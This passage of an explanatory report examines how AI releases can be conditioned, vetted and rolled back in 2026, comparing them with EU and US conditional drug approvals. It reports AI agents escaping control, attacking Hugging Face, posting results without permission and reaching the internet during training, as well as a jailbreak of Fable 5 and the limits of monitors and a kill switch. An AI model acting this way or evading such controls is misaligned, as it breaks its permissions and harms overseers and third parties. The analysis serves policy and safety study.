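In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a framework for the federal government to vet the most advanced models for national security risks. The vetting is voluntary for developers and can last up to 30 days before release. Disputes within the administration over how strict and mandatory it should be had delayed the order for weeks, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*.

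Before the framework was ready, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. On 26 June OpenAI released Sol as a preview to about 20 customers the administration had approved, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026).

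OpenAI complied with a request, not an order. But two weeks earlier, the government had issued a directive that led Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, so OpenAI might have faced consequences for refusing. Axios' source said OpenAI was already working with the administration on the release before the directive.

The preview had only some of the parts of a good condition. The permitted use was clear, and the doubt was fairly clear, since officials wanted to be sure that a model with "Mythos-like" capability had adequate safeguards. But neither news report mentions a pass mark or a binding date, and Altman told staff only that he hoped for a wider release a "couple of weeks later". OpenAI also maintained that Sol did not cross its own risk threshold, so it and the officials may not have agreed on what had to be proved.

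Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that the administration was deciding "company by company" who could have the newest model, with no law, process or oversight behind the decisions, according to WCCB Charlotte's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*. OpenAI accepted the limit but said this kind of government approval should not become the long-term default. Trahan's objection is hard to answer because, without published criteria, nobody can tell whether a decision was made for security reasons or as a political favour.

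The preview led to a wider release. By August, OpenAI was using Sol as the general model to compare with its specialised cyber models. It is unclear what the government had tested in the meantime, or whether any result would have kept the model restricted.

### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on the day the company announced its embedded assessors. Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He calls this a public nuisance and wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up the profits from them.

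California claims that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a higher number than the company had made public, and accuses it of stonewalling the investigation, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has engaged constructively with the attorney general.

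No court has ruled on these claims. If the state wins, a judge could turn specific safeguards into legal duties, but only for a developer that has already caused trouble. Bonta also argues that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive. That argument could make developers liable for breaking voluntary conditions they have advertised, but it may also tempt them to promise less or use vaguer words.

### The European Commission

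Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which include the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the provider to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

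These powers are set by law, and they apply to American companies that offer their models in the EU. But a developer doesn't need the Commission's approval to release a model. The Commission can impose measures against a systemic risk only if it has a serious and substantiated concern, so doubt about a safeguard may not be enough. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, asks them to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues point out that it doesn't specify what this means in practice.

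It is also unclear how far the Commission has used its powers, because it can request documents without announcing the request. No public Commission order is known to have changed the release of GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4 Argon.

The Act provides one way to make a condition enforceable. While the Commission is discussing a systemic risk with a developer, the developer can offer commitments to reduce it, and the Commission can make them binding. A developer could offer to run the monitor test, with its 400 attempts, lower bound and 1 March date. Once the Commission had made the commitment binding, the developer could no longer waive the test or move the date on its own.

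## Can a release be undone if the doubt proves justified?

Rollback means narrowing or withdrawing access to a model after release. A developer can roll back a hosted model, which runs on its own servers, but not open weights. A condition that reduces access on a set date is useful only if the developer can roll back the release.

### Ways to take access back

Most early work on dangerous AI models dealt with tests before release. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, asked what a developer should do when those tests miss something. They borrowed their answer from the way cybersecurity teams handle incidents, and sorted the possible measures into five kinds:

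| Correction | Examples |
|---|---|
| Restrict users | Block an account or a group, or keep only users on an approved list |
| Limit frequency | Cap the number of requests per hour |
| Restrict capabilities or features | Tighten the filters on answers, or stop customers from retraining the model |
| Restrict uses | Ban high-stakes applications, or stop the model from browsing the web |
| Shut down | Take the model off the market, cut its power or destroy it |

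A developer can combine these measures. In a hypothetical case from the same work, a company raises its hourly limit on requests, and customers build agents that run all day. Someone then uses the agents to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except customers it approved in advance, such as emergency services. It lifts the limit months later, after identifying the attackers and adding other restrictions.

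Returning customers to an earlier model is often the mildest form of withdrawal because they can keep working, but it only helps if the earlier model lacks the same fault. O'Brien and colleagues therefore include the option of withdrawing several versions at once.

### Detection, decision and interruption

Before a rollback can prevent anything, the developer has to notice the problem, decide to act and carry out the decision. If harm accumulates at a steady rate:

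harm before the rollback takes effect = harm per hour × (hours to detect + hours to decide + hours to carry out)

Detection can take up most of this time. OpenAI learned of its agents' attack on Hugging Face about a week after it happened, so deciding an hour faster would have shortened the total time by only about 0.6%.

A company can be slow to decide to withdraw a model because it loses revenue and may lose customers to a less careful competitor. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers settle in advance who may make the decision and which observations require action. They would let some corrections start automatically, which makes sense when a failure could spread before a committee can meet. But automatic rules only cover failures that somebody foresaw, so staff also need the authority to act on their own judgement.

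Customers also have to be able to cope with the interruption. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific text, after three days because it made things up. Few customers could have come to depend on either in that time. If a hospital or a power company had built a system on a model, a sudden shutdown could kill people. O'Brien and colleagues want such customers to have a fallback, such as a weaker model or human staff, and want developers to write contracts that let them restrict access. Without these preparations, a developer may hesitate to withdraw a widely used model even when it has good evidence of danger.

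### Harms that outlast a rollback

Rollback stops new use of a model but doesn't reverse what people or the model have already done. When an internal OpenAI model posted its benchmark results publicly without permission, OpenAI quickly closed the posting. But other participants had already seen the method, and six successive record-setting entries credit it, including one produced by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The method was a harmless way to train a small language model faster, but people could have copied a dangerous output just as easily.

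An exploit made with a model also keeps working after the developer closes the user's account, until the owners of the vulnerable machines patch them. One complete answer on how to make a pathogen could be all a user needs, and restricting the model later would not take that knowledge away.

If someone steals the weights, shutting down the official service cuts off honest customers but not the thief, who still has a copy. One company's leak can also force another company to withdraw its model. In a second hypothetical case from O'Brien and colleagues, attackers use a leaked model to find ways past the filters of a stronger, hosted one. The hosted model's developer considers keeping it available to approved customers but decides against this because the attackers might break into those customers' accounts.

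### Reversals in 2025 and 2026

| Model | Access withdrawn | Reason | Who decided | What came back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update to GPT-4o | From 28 April 2025 | It flattered users | OpenAI | The previous version, within about a day |
| Claude Fable 5 | 12 June 2026 | Report of a jailbreak | The US government ordered a limit, and Anthropic cut off everyone to comply | The same model with a new filter, on 1 July |
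| Claude Mythos 5 | 12 June 2026 | Same directive | Same | Access for some US organisations, after approval on 26 June |
| OpenAI's long-running internal model | No date published | Unwanted actions that earlier tests had missed | OpenAI | Limited access with new monitoring, some weeks before 20 July 2026 |

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version praised users excessively and endorsed bad ideas, and many users complained. OpenAI later said that some of its testers had thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the measured results and a trial with a small group of users had looked good, and it had no specific test for flattery. OpenAI could easily roll back the update because the previous version was ready and most customers preferred it. A developer can't count on such an easy rollback when it has to remove a dangerous ability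 that customers find useful.

The US directive reached Anthropic three days after the company released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using them. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. A developer can limit a rollback to certain users only if it can identify them. Customers could still fall back on Anthropic's other models.

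According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic later traced it to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Anthropic thought this was far too little to justify a recall. In its tests, several weaker models could find the same flaws, and every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic argued that if governments withdrew models over every narrow jailbreak, they would stop nearly all new releases, because no developer can prevent such jailbreaks entirely.

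The comparison with weaker models is good evidence that the demonstration itself did little harm. It doesn't show that the same method would have failed on harder tasks, and officials had reason to worry that it might work, because someone had got past the safeguards of such a capable model within days. A temporary shutdown could also be lifted later, whereas nobody could have reversed a successful attack. But these reasons support a short pause for testing better than a suspension of almost three weeks with no stated condition for ending it.

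Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US Commerce Department's AI testing body, examined the safeguards from before and after the suspension. Anthropic reports that they found both extraordinarily strong. That finding supports Anthropic's side, especially since the directive came from the same department, as *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports. But the public knows of the finding only through Anthropic.

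Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Harmless coding work is also interrupted more often than before. The classifier repaired one known weakness, but this gives little indication of how many unknown ones remain.

Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, started to return before Fable 5. Its users were a small, known group, so the government could approve some of them without opening the model to the public. Anthropic was still negotiating access for its other partners, including those abroad, when the controls on Fable 5 ended. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the settlement as a "fragile truce".

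**OpenAI's internal model.** Before restoring access to the model built for long tasks, OpenAI trained it to remember instructions better over long sessions. It also added a monitor that examines each session as a whole, because a series of steps can be harmful even if each looks acceptable by itself. The monitor can pause the session and let the user decide whether to continue.

OpenAI then replayed some situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more than the old ones, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. This is a reasonable way to test a repair, but the situations were few and OpenAI already knew about them. OpenAI also reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access, which is modest evidence from a small group of employees.

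### Did anyone publish the trigger beforehand?

None of these reversals appears to have followed a published trigger. OpenAI wasn't measuring flattery in GPT-4o, and it named no threshold that led to the pause in its account of the internal model. In the Fable 5 case, Anthropic pointed out that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak.

Anthropic, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, has since proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks. They would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attacker needs and how easily others can find it. The Amazon finding would presumably score low on the first measure. For the most severe class, Anthropic promised to start on countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity.

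Such scores could shorten the next dispute, but the proposal of 30 June didn't set a score at which a developer must withdraw a model. Anthropic's example of the most severe class was a jailbreak that attackers were already using to devastate power grids or banks, so a useful trigger for withdrawal would have to come before that point.

OpenAI came closer with its August rule that staff pause research unless they can show in time that an alert is false. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the rule covers likely violations of critical security boundaries. It applies to trial-and-reward training and to evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools, and to other tool use by GPT-6 Astra. The rule is valuable because it makes pausing the default, so staff don't have to prove danger before they stop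 the model.

The September incident, in which a model in training reached the internet, may have been the first prominent use of this rule, which OpenAI had published the month before. OpenAI's monitor detected the breach, and the company stopped the run. The 11-day halt that followed went beyond what the rule required. But OpenAI does not appear to have published how long each step took. Nobody outside the company was using the model, so the case doesn't show that OpenAI would act as readily if millions of customers would lose access.

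### Control Room

ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) describes Control Room, a central system that OpenAI introduced in November 2026 for stopping its models during research. A researcher's job registers with Control Room and receives an identifier linked to an approved safety case. Whenever the job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission. If a person or a monitoring system has ordered a stop, the software rejects the request.

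The delay occurs because the system stores permissions briefly instead of checking them each time. OpenAI puts it at no more than 35 seconds and wants to reduce it to zero. If Control Room itself fails, the models stop as well, so an attacker can't escape its controls by disabling it. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, this protection first covered research on frontier models and was to reach the rest within days. OpenAI also checks continually for models running outside the system.

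Under OpenAI's August targets, detecting a problem and deciding to order a stop could take up to an hour, so Control Room's 35 seconds would be less than 1% of the total time. An agent that acts every five seconds could take about 720 actions in that hour, compared with seven in the 35 seconds. A monitor that detects the problem can also trigger a stop directly, which could save most of the hour.

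CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that Control Room cuts off the model's output but doesn't end the program that was using it. If an agent has already started a harmful script, or installed one on someone else's computer, that script could keep running. OpenAI has not said how often it has used the system or published independent tests of it. As announced, Control Room covers research work, including training, evaluation and data processing, so it would not by itself withdraw a model from ChatGPT's customers.

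### Open weights

O'Brien and colleagues excluded open models from their framework because a developer can't enforce the restrictions on them. The developer can delete the official download and change the licence, but people who already have the files can keep using and sharing them. This happened with the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. As Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* recounts, people discovered after its release that it could produce child sexual abuse material. The model was eventually taken down but still circulates widely.

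*Beyond the Binary* (2026), which proposes tiered release for open models, notes that users can also retrain a downloaded model to get around its built-in protections. The developer can't detect this by monitoring its own servers, and an update on those servers doesn't repair the downloaded copies.

A release that cannot be undone should meet a higher standard. In the earlier safety case example, a hosted model could stay available because its risk was forecast to be 90 in a month's time, below the limit of 100, and the developer could respond within that month. With open weights, the developer has no effective response, so if the next month added another 30, the risk would reach 120 and exceed the limit. The same evidence can therefore justify hosting a model but not publishing its weights. The assessment must also allow for tools and training methods that other people will invent later.

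Open weights do have an advantage when a withdrawal is mistaken. A company running a downloaded model in June 2026 didn't have to worry about losing it the same evening because of a government letter. Researchers can also examine the model without the developer's permission. The question is how dangerous a model must be before these benefits no longer justify an irreversible release.

### DeepSeek's three levels

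DeepSeek, a Chinese developer known for publishing its weights, addressed this question in a policy released on 3 December 2026. It assesses cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation and loss of human control separately. A model that is mediocre overall can therefore face strict rules if it is very good at hacking. The levels, as IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* lists them, depend on how a model compares with its competitors:

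| Level | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | DeepSeek may publish |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the global frontier | Analysis against "red lines", strict risk reduction, explicit approval and tests without guardrails; DeepSeek also considers publishing in stages |
| L3 | At or above the global frontier | No publication unless DeepSeek shows and records an adequate safety margin between the remaining risk and its red lines |

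DeepSeek decides separately whether to offer a model through its own service and whether to release it for download, so approval for its website doesn't authorise a download, as Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) reports. If DeepSeek can't show the margin for an L3 model, it can delay publication, substitute another version or limit some of the model's abilities, according to Inc. Russia. It may still offer the model through its own service.

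Testing without guardrails is a sensible requirement. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains that DeepSeek turns off its online service's protections for these tests, since a downloaded copy would run without them. The model may still refuse requests because of its training, but users can remove those refusals too. A thorough test would therefore include retraining the model to comply with dangerous requests.

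Publishing in stages is less useful for weights than for a hosted service. DeepSeek could offer the model online first, or publish a smaller version, and stop if it found a problem. But if no problems appeared online, that would be partly because of the service's filters, and, as with GPT-2, it could withhold only the versions it had not yet published.

Comparing a model with its competitors makes practical sense, because a weaker hacking model probably adds little danger if people can already download a better one. But the standard changes whenever another developer releases a stronger model. If a careless company released weights at the global frontier, a slightly weaker DeepSeek model would fall into L1, however dangerous it was.

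DeepSeek itself judges the safety margin. Inc. Russia reports that an internal ethics committee approves L2 releases. Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* reports that the company documents the margin internally for L3, and that its red lines rest mainly on expert judgement and the emerging international discussion. None of these news accounts mentions an outside reviewer or a numerical margin.

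Chinese developers have also published little that would let outsiders check such judgements. Actualno cites a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found published safety test results for only 3.6% of 857 models from nine leading Chinese AI companies. DeepSeek could publish its reasons and have outsiders repeat the tests before releasing any L3 weights. If outsiders found a mistake after the release, they could warn the people who would have to defend against the model, but DeepSeek could no longer withdraw it.

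## What happened to medicines approved on condition, and does the model carry over to AI?

Most AI developers' rules for releasing a model whose safeguards may be inadequate are only a few years old. The European Union has approved some medicines on incomplete data since 2006, with obligations and deadlines attached to each approval. Its record shows how often companies delivered the missing evidence and what regulators did when that evidence was bad.

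### Four criteria and a yearly renewal

A company that wants to sell a new medicine across the EU usually applies to the European Medicines Agency (EMA). A scientific committee assesses the data, and the European Commission makes the formal decision. Under a conditional marketing authorisation, the company may supply part of the clinical data after approval. This route is only open to medicines for life-threatening or seriously debilitating diseases, rare diseases and public health emergencies. EMA's *Guideline on the scientific application and the practical arrangements necessary to implement* (2016) explains the four criteria that a medicine must also meet:

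1. On the available evidence, its benefits outweigh its risks.
2. The company will probably be able to provide comprehensive data.
3. The medicine meets an unmet medical need, because no satisfactory treatment exists or because it offers a major advantage over those that do.
4. The benefit to public health of having it now outweighs the risk of not yet having the remaining data.

The first criterion for a conditional authorisation requires the committee to have already judged that the medicine does more good than harm, even though it lacks the comprehensive data that would confirm this. For example, the committee may know that a drug shrinks tumours and what its common side effects are, but not whether patients live longer. Outside emergencies, the laboratory and manufacturing data must be complete. EMA also expects the medicine to be particularly promising, because nobody can estimate precisely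 how much risk the missing data would reveal.

The committee turns some applications down. EMA's *Conditional marketing authorisation*, a review of the first ten years, counts 30 conditional authorisations and 22 unsuccessful applications for which the committee had discussed conditional authorisation. In 19 of the 22, the committee did not find that the benefits outweighed the risks. The companies withdrew the other three after a favourable opinion, because ongoing trials had produced worrying results.

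The company has to supply the missing data under specific obligations, which are legally binding and public. Most require it to finish a clinical trial by a set date. The authorisation lasts one year. At least six months before it expires, the company has to apply for renewal and report its progress, and the committee reassesses the balance of benefits and risks. The Commission can renew, change, suspend or revoke the authorisation. Once the company has met all its obligations, it can apply to convert the authorisation into a standard one, which currently lasts five years before its first renewal.

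The second criterion is meant to reduce the risk that approval stops the research. EMA asks the company to show in advance that it can still recruit patients, and may refuse approval if timely results look unlikely. In the first decade, 48 of the 77 studies EMA required were already in progress when the medicine was approved.

The United States has had a related route, accelerated approval, since 1992. It typically relies on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as tumour shrinkage that stands in for what patients care about, such as living longer. The surrogate must be reasonably likely to predict a real benefit, and the company must then run a trial to confirm that benefit. The EU allows surrogates too, but it also accepts other gaps in the evidence, such as a short follow-up or a small number of patients. An EU conditional authorisation expires after a year unless it is renewed, whereas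 an American accelerated approval continues until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) withdraws it or the company gives it up.

### How often did the evidence arrive on time?

By the end of June 2016, 11 of the EU's first 30 conditional authorisations had become standard ones, after about four years on average. The fastest took six months and the slowest just over seven years. Companies had withdrawn two influenza vaccines for commercial reasons, and the other 17 medicines were still conditional. The EU had not revoked or suspended any of the 30.

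EMA found that companies had submitted results more than a month late for only 4 of 57 completed obligations, or 7%. A Utrecht University study, *Postauthorization Changes to Specific Obligations of Conditionally Authorized Medicines* (Bloem, Mantel-Teeuwisse and colleagues, 2019), found much more delay. The data came late for 55% of the 69 obligations it followed, which applied to 26 medicines that the EU had authorised between 2006 and 2016.

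Much of the gap probably comes from different definitions of "late". EMA compared each submission with the due date in force at the time, so a company that got an extension and met the new date counted as on time. EMA had extended 17 of the 57 due dates, seven of them by more than a year. Counting all 17 as late raises the total to between 17 and 21 of 57, or 30% to 37%, depending on how many of them were also late against the new date. EMA also grouped together 33 submissions that arrived within a month before or after the due date, and some of those would be late under a stricter count.

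How delays are counted matters because patients take the medicine while the required studies are unfinished. The maker of Caprelsa, a thyroid cancer drug, was obliged to compare patients whose tumours have a mutation in a gene called RET with patients whose tumours do not. Recruitment was slow, and EMA extended the deadline by 1,735 days, almost five years, which it does not count as a delay. The EU stopped authorising the drug for patients without the mutation 11 years after approving it.

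Some extensions had better reasons. A trial that measures survival takes longer if patients live longer than expected. The makers of the breast cancer drug Tyverb stopped a study of brain metastases because too few patients developed them. Bloem and colleagues found 39 changes to 27 of the obligations, but only four of the changes were substantial. The researchers suggest that the changes may reflect that regulators were still looking for ways to reduce uncertainty.

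*Post-Marketing Requirements for Cancer Drugs Approved by the European Medicines Agency, 2004–2014* (Cherla, Mossialos and colleagues, 2022) is a broader study, covering 200 requirements for 45 cancer drugs at least five years after approval. Companies had completed 60% of the requirements, another 10% were still within their deadlines, and 30% were delayed. The researchers counted an extended deadline as a delay, and they counted a requirement as completed if EMA had removed it from the list, which may include some that EMA had dropped.

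Of the 45 drugs, 39 had permanent authorisation by the end of the study. Only 12 of the 45 had been conditional, which makes this figure less alarming. For the others, "permanent" means that they had passed the five-year renewal that then applied to ordinary medicines. Unfinished work reduced a drug's chances only slightly, since 24 of the 30 drugs with ongoing or delayed requirements gained permanent authorisation, compared with all 15 that had no outstanding requirements.

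Some evidence suggests that yearly renewal makes companies hurry. *Approval of Cancer Drugs With Uncertain Therapeutic Value*, a comparison of European and American decisions, found that obligations were delayed by a median of 6 months under EU conditional authorisation and 29 months under regular approval. In the US, the medians were zero under accelerated approval and 17.5 months under regular approval. Different drugs went through the special and regular routes, so the special routes may not have caused the whole difference. The American figures also understate delays, because they count as fulfilled on time five cases in which the FDA had released manufacturers from their obligations.

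### The newest cohort

*Conditional approval of oncology medicines in Europe (2017–2022)* (Urroz-Elizalde, Moraga-Alapont and colleagues, 2026) followed 26 cancer medicines until 31 March 2025. By then 14 still had conditional authorisation, 10 had standard authorisation and 2 had left the market.

Missed deadlines explain only a few of the 14. Four had passed the last due date listed by Urroz-Elizalde and colleagues, and ten still had time left. The median time from approval to the last due date was almost four years, and nine medicines had more than five. A regulator that sets distant deadlines can truthfully report good compliance while patients wait as long for an answer as they would if shorter deadlines were missed.

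The evidence at approval was thin. Of the 28 main studies behind these medicines, 26 had no comparison group, and half measured efficacy in about 100 patients or fewer. Of the 18 medicines scored on a European scale of clinical benefit, only 3 reached the level for substantial benefit. Even so, Spain's public health system agreed to pay for 22 of the 26 medicines, after a median of 2.4 years. The median time until a medicine was converted to full approval or withdrawn was about 4.5 years, so doctors and patients had usually come to rely on these drugs before the regulator made a final decision.

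Conversion to standard authorisation does not always mean the original judgment was right. The EU first authorised rucaparib for women whose ovarian cancer had returned after at least two courses of chemotherapy. A later trial did not show that women lived longer on rucaparib than on chemotherapy, and the EU stopped authorising it for that use. The drug still gained standard authorisation for another use.

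By the end of 2023 the EU had granted 89 conditional authorisations, according to Maksimova, van Thiel and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing ethical norms and duties for the introduction of new medicines*. At least four of those medicines (Lartruvo, Blenrep, Ocaliva and Translarna), or about one in 22, have since lost their authorisation because later evidence did not support them. Withdrawals may be rare because the committee's first judgment is usually sound, or because regulators find it hard to withdraw a drug that people already use. *The challenges of access to innovative medicines with limited evidence* takes the second view and argues that these approvals are barely ever reversed. The individual cases support both explanations.

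### Two drugs that failed their trials in Europe

Lartruvo, a treatment for a group of rare cancers called soft tissue sarcomas, shows the system working well. The EU authorised it in 2016 based on one small trial in which patients appeared to live longer. The company had to report the results of a larger trial by January 2020. Manellari, Musazzi and colleagues recount in *Marketing authorisations for unmet medical needs* that the larger trial randomly assigned 509 patients to chemotherapy with either Lartruvo or a placebo. The company gave EMA the first results a year early, in January 2019. Lartruvo had not extended survival, and the EU revoked the authorisation less than three years after granting it.

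Translarna took much longer. It treats boys whose Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease, is caused by a particular type of mutation. EMA's advisers had told the company, PTC Therapeutics, to show an effect on both disability and muscle strength, but it based its main trial on one measure, how far a boy could walk in six minutes. That trial of 174 patients narrowly missed its statistical goal. The EU still granted a conditional authorisation in 2014 because the results looked promising and these boys had no comparable treatment.

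PTC carried out the second trial that the EU required, but in November 2016 the committee concluded that the trial had not confirmed that Translarna's benefits outweighed its risks. The committee required another trial instead of refusing renewal. In 2022 this trial also missed its main goal, which concerned a subgroup of boys. PTC pointed out that, among all the boys in the trial, those on Translarna had declined somewhat more slowly.

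In September 2023 the committee recommended against renewal, as Citeline's *Lebrikizumab Among Nine Drugs To Get EMA Nod* reported. PTC asked for a re-examination, and the committee reached the same conclusion in January 2024. The Commission then sent the case back for further consideration instead of ending the authorisation. In March 2025, after two more negative opinions, it declined to renew Translarna, which cost more than €200,000 for a year's treatment. That was ten years and eight months after approval, and more than eight years after the first confirmatory trial failed.

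The committee had reasons to be patient. Trials in rare diseases are small and can miss a modest effect, the drug seemed reasonably safe, and a boy who loses the ability to walk does not regain it. But a yearly expiry date could not force a decision while the committee could renew the authorisation and set another task. Translarna's trial result was open to dispute, unlike Lartruvo's clear result on survival, so regulators would have done better to agree beforehand what to do if a result was ambiguous.

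Courts can also add delay. When the Commission revoked its approval of the liver drug Ocaliva in September 2024, the EU's General Court suspended the decision for almost three months while it considered the company's request for interim relief.

### Makena

In 2011 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a hormone injection for pregnant women who had already had a premature baby. The main trial included 463 women. Of those who received the hormone, 36% gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% on placebo. The FDA accepted the reduction in early births as a surrogate for healthier babies.

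The confirmatory trial had begun before approval, but American women could soon get the drug from their own doctors, so they had little reason to join the trial and risk getting a placebo. Fewer than a quarter of the 1,708 participants were in the US. In 2019 the company reported that about 11% of the women in each group had given birth before 35 weeks, and that the babies did no better with the drug than without it.

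The FDA's outside advisers voted 9 to 7 for withdrawal that October. The agency proposed withdrawal a year later, and Makena's owner asked for a hearing, arguing that most women in the new trial had a lower risk than the American women in the first one and that the drug might still help those at high risk. At the hearing in October 2022, the advisers voted 14 to 1 for withdrawal. The FDA withdrew Makena in April 2023, 12 years after approval and four years after the trial failed.

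The objection about the different populations was reasonable, but it arose partly because approval had made the American trial hard to run. A company should not be able to use that difficulty as a reason to keep its product on the market. Eight years of sales had not shown whether Makena worked, either. Most women in the placebo group did not give birth early, so a doctor who prescribed Makena would have seen mostly good outcomes even though the drug did nothing.

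### How the rules are changing

Congress changed accelerated approval in December 2022. The FDA can now require a company to have its confirmatory trial under way before approval, and the agency must specify the trial's conditions by the date of approval. The company must report progress every 180 days. If it does not pursue the trial diligently or the trial fails, the FDA can withdraw the drug through a faster procedure. The company can still object in writing and meet senior officials, but it no longer gets the kind of hearing that Makena's owner waited two years for.

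*Comparison of the new Japanese legislation for expedited approval* describes how Japan's conditional approvals for regenerative medicines, such as treatments made from living cells, end automatically if the company doesn't obtain a standard approval in time. The authorities therefore don't have to force a product off the market, which can be hard in the US. The article gives the example of midodrine, a low-blood-pressure drug of doubtful efficacy that the FDA found difficult to withdraw after appeals from patients and doctors. However, Japan can extend its deadlines. HeartSheet, a heart treatment grown from a patient's own muscle cells, had an initial limit of five years and got three more before an expert panel rejected it in 2024.

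The EU has completed its largest reform of medicines law in two decades. The member states' governments adopted it in September 2026, according to Mondaq's *A New Era For EU Pharma*, and the European Parliament gave its final approval in November, according to CursDeGuvernare's *Noi norme europene pentru industria pharma*. HealthStat.gr's *Δημοσιεύτηκε η νέα φαρμακευτική νομοθεσία στην Ευρώπη* (2026) reports that the EU published the texts on 3 December and that the new rules apply from December 2028. Authorisations will then have no time limit unless EMA's committees require a renewal for safety reasons, according to Debrecen Sun's *EMA welcomes political agreement on new EU pharmaceutical legislation* (2025). This makes converting a conditional authorisation to a standard one more important, because a company with a standard authorisation will no longer routinely face a renewal after five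 years.

The EU still uses the conditional route. EMA's *Monthly statistics report* (2026) lists eight recommendations for conditional authorisation in 2024, eight in 2025 and four in the first half of 2026.

### Clozapine and controlled access

Medicine also has a version of vetted access. Since 2007 the FDA has been able to require special safety programmes for risky drugs, and some limit who may prescribe, dispense or receive the drug. Earlier programmes worked similarly. The clozapine programme lasted longest, in various forms, and best shows the drawbacks.

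Clozapine helps some people with schizophrenia when other drugs have failed, but in a small share of patients it destroys the white blood cells that fight infection. Eight patients in Finland died in 1975, and manufacturers withdrew the drug in several countries. The FDA approved it in 1989 on the condition that pharmacies dispense it only to patients with a recent, satisfactory blood test. Later rules required doctors and pharmacies to be certified and patients to be on a register. Patients were tested weekly for six months, every two weeks for the next six, and monthly after that.

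Honigfeld and colleagues (1998) examined the register's first five years. Among about 99,500 patients, 382 developed the most serious form of the blood disorder and 12 died of it. At the rates seen before the programme, up to 149 deaths would have been expected. The difference is large, although the comparison with earlier patients is imperfect because doctors had also learned to recognise and treat the disorder.

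The restrictions also kept the drug from people who needed it. Some doctors avoided clozapine because of the paperwork, and patients could lose their supply if a test result did not arrive. When the FDA moved the programme to a new system in 2021, so many doctors and pharmacies had trouble accessing it that the agency told them it would not enforce some of the rules. The FDA ended the programme in 2025. It still recommends the blood tests, but pharmacies no longer have to see the results.

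Clozapine's programme tested patients' blood repeatedly, and each test could reveal a shortage of white cells before it became severe, whereas a developer that vets security firms usually checks them most closely at the start. The blood tests both protected patients and produced data, and vetted access to AI mostly does not do both. The nearest equivalent for a cyber model would be monitoring every session, but no monitor identifies an attack as reliably as a blood count identifies a shortage of white cells. The FDA also took more than 35 years to decide it could drop the restriction, so a developer that starts a vetting programme should decide early what evidence would let it stop.

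### Who takes the risk?

A cancer patient who takes a conditionally approved drug bears most of the risk and may get the benefit. With an AI model that has cyber capabilities, the customer gets the benefit, but the harm may fall on a hospital that did not agree to take part and cannot opt out.

Consent in medicine is weaker than it looks, though. Maksimova and colleagues cite research on trials of experimental cancer treatments in which around 80% of patients did not understand that the benefit was uncertain. Desperate patients may also hope for too much. But a patient can at least refuse the drug, and the doctor has a duty to explain the risks. This is a reason to limit conditional permission for AI, where possible, to uses in which the user bears most of the risk, such as a company testing its own network.

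The four criteria are still useful for AI, and the first may be the most useful. In the earlier example, full release with a 20% doubt about the safeguards had a negative expected value, so it would fail the first criterion even if the developer promised better evidence soon. With a 5% doubt, the developer could have asked for conditional approval. The third criterion, unmet need, would also exclude many releases. Defenders who have no other way to find dangerous flaws have something like an unmet need, but a slightly better chatbot for the general public doesn't meet one.

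### Evidence that goes out of date

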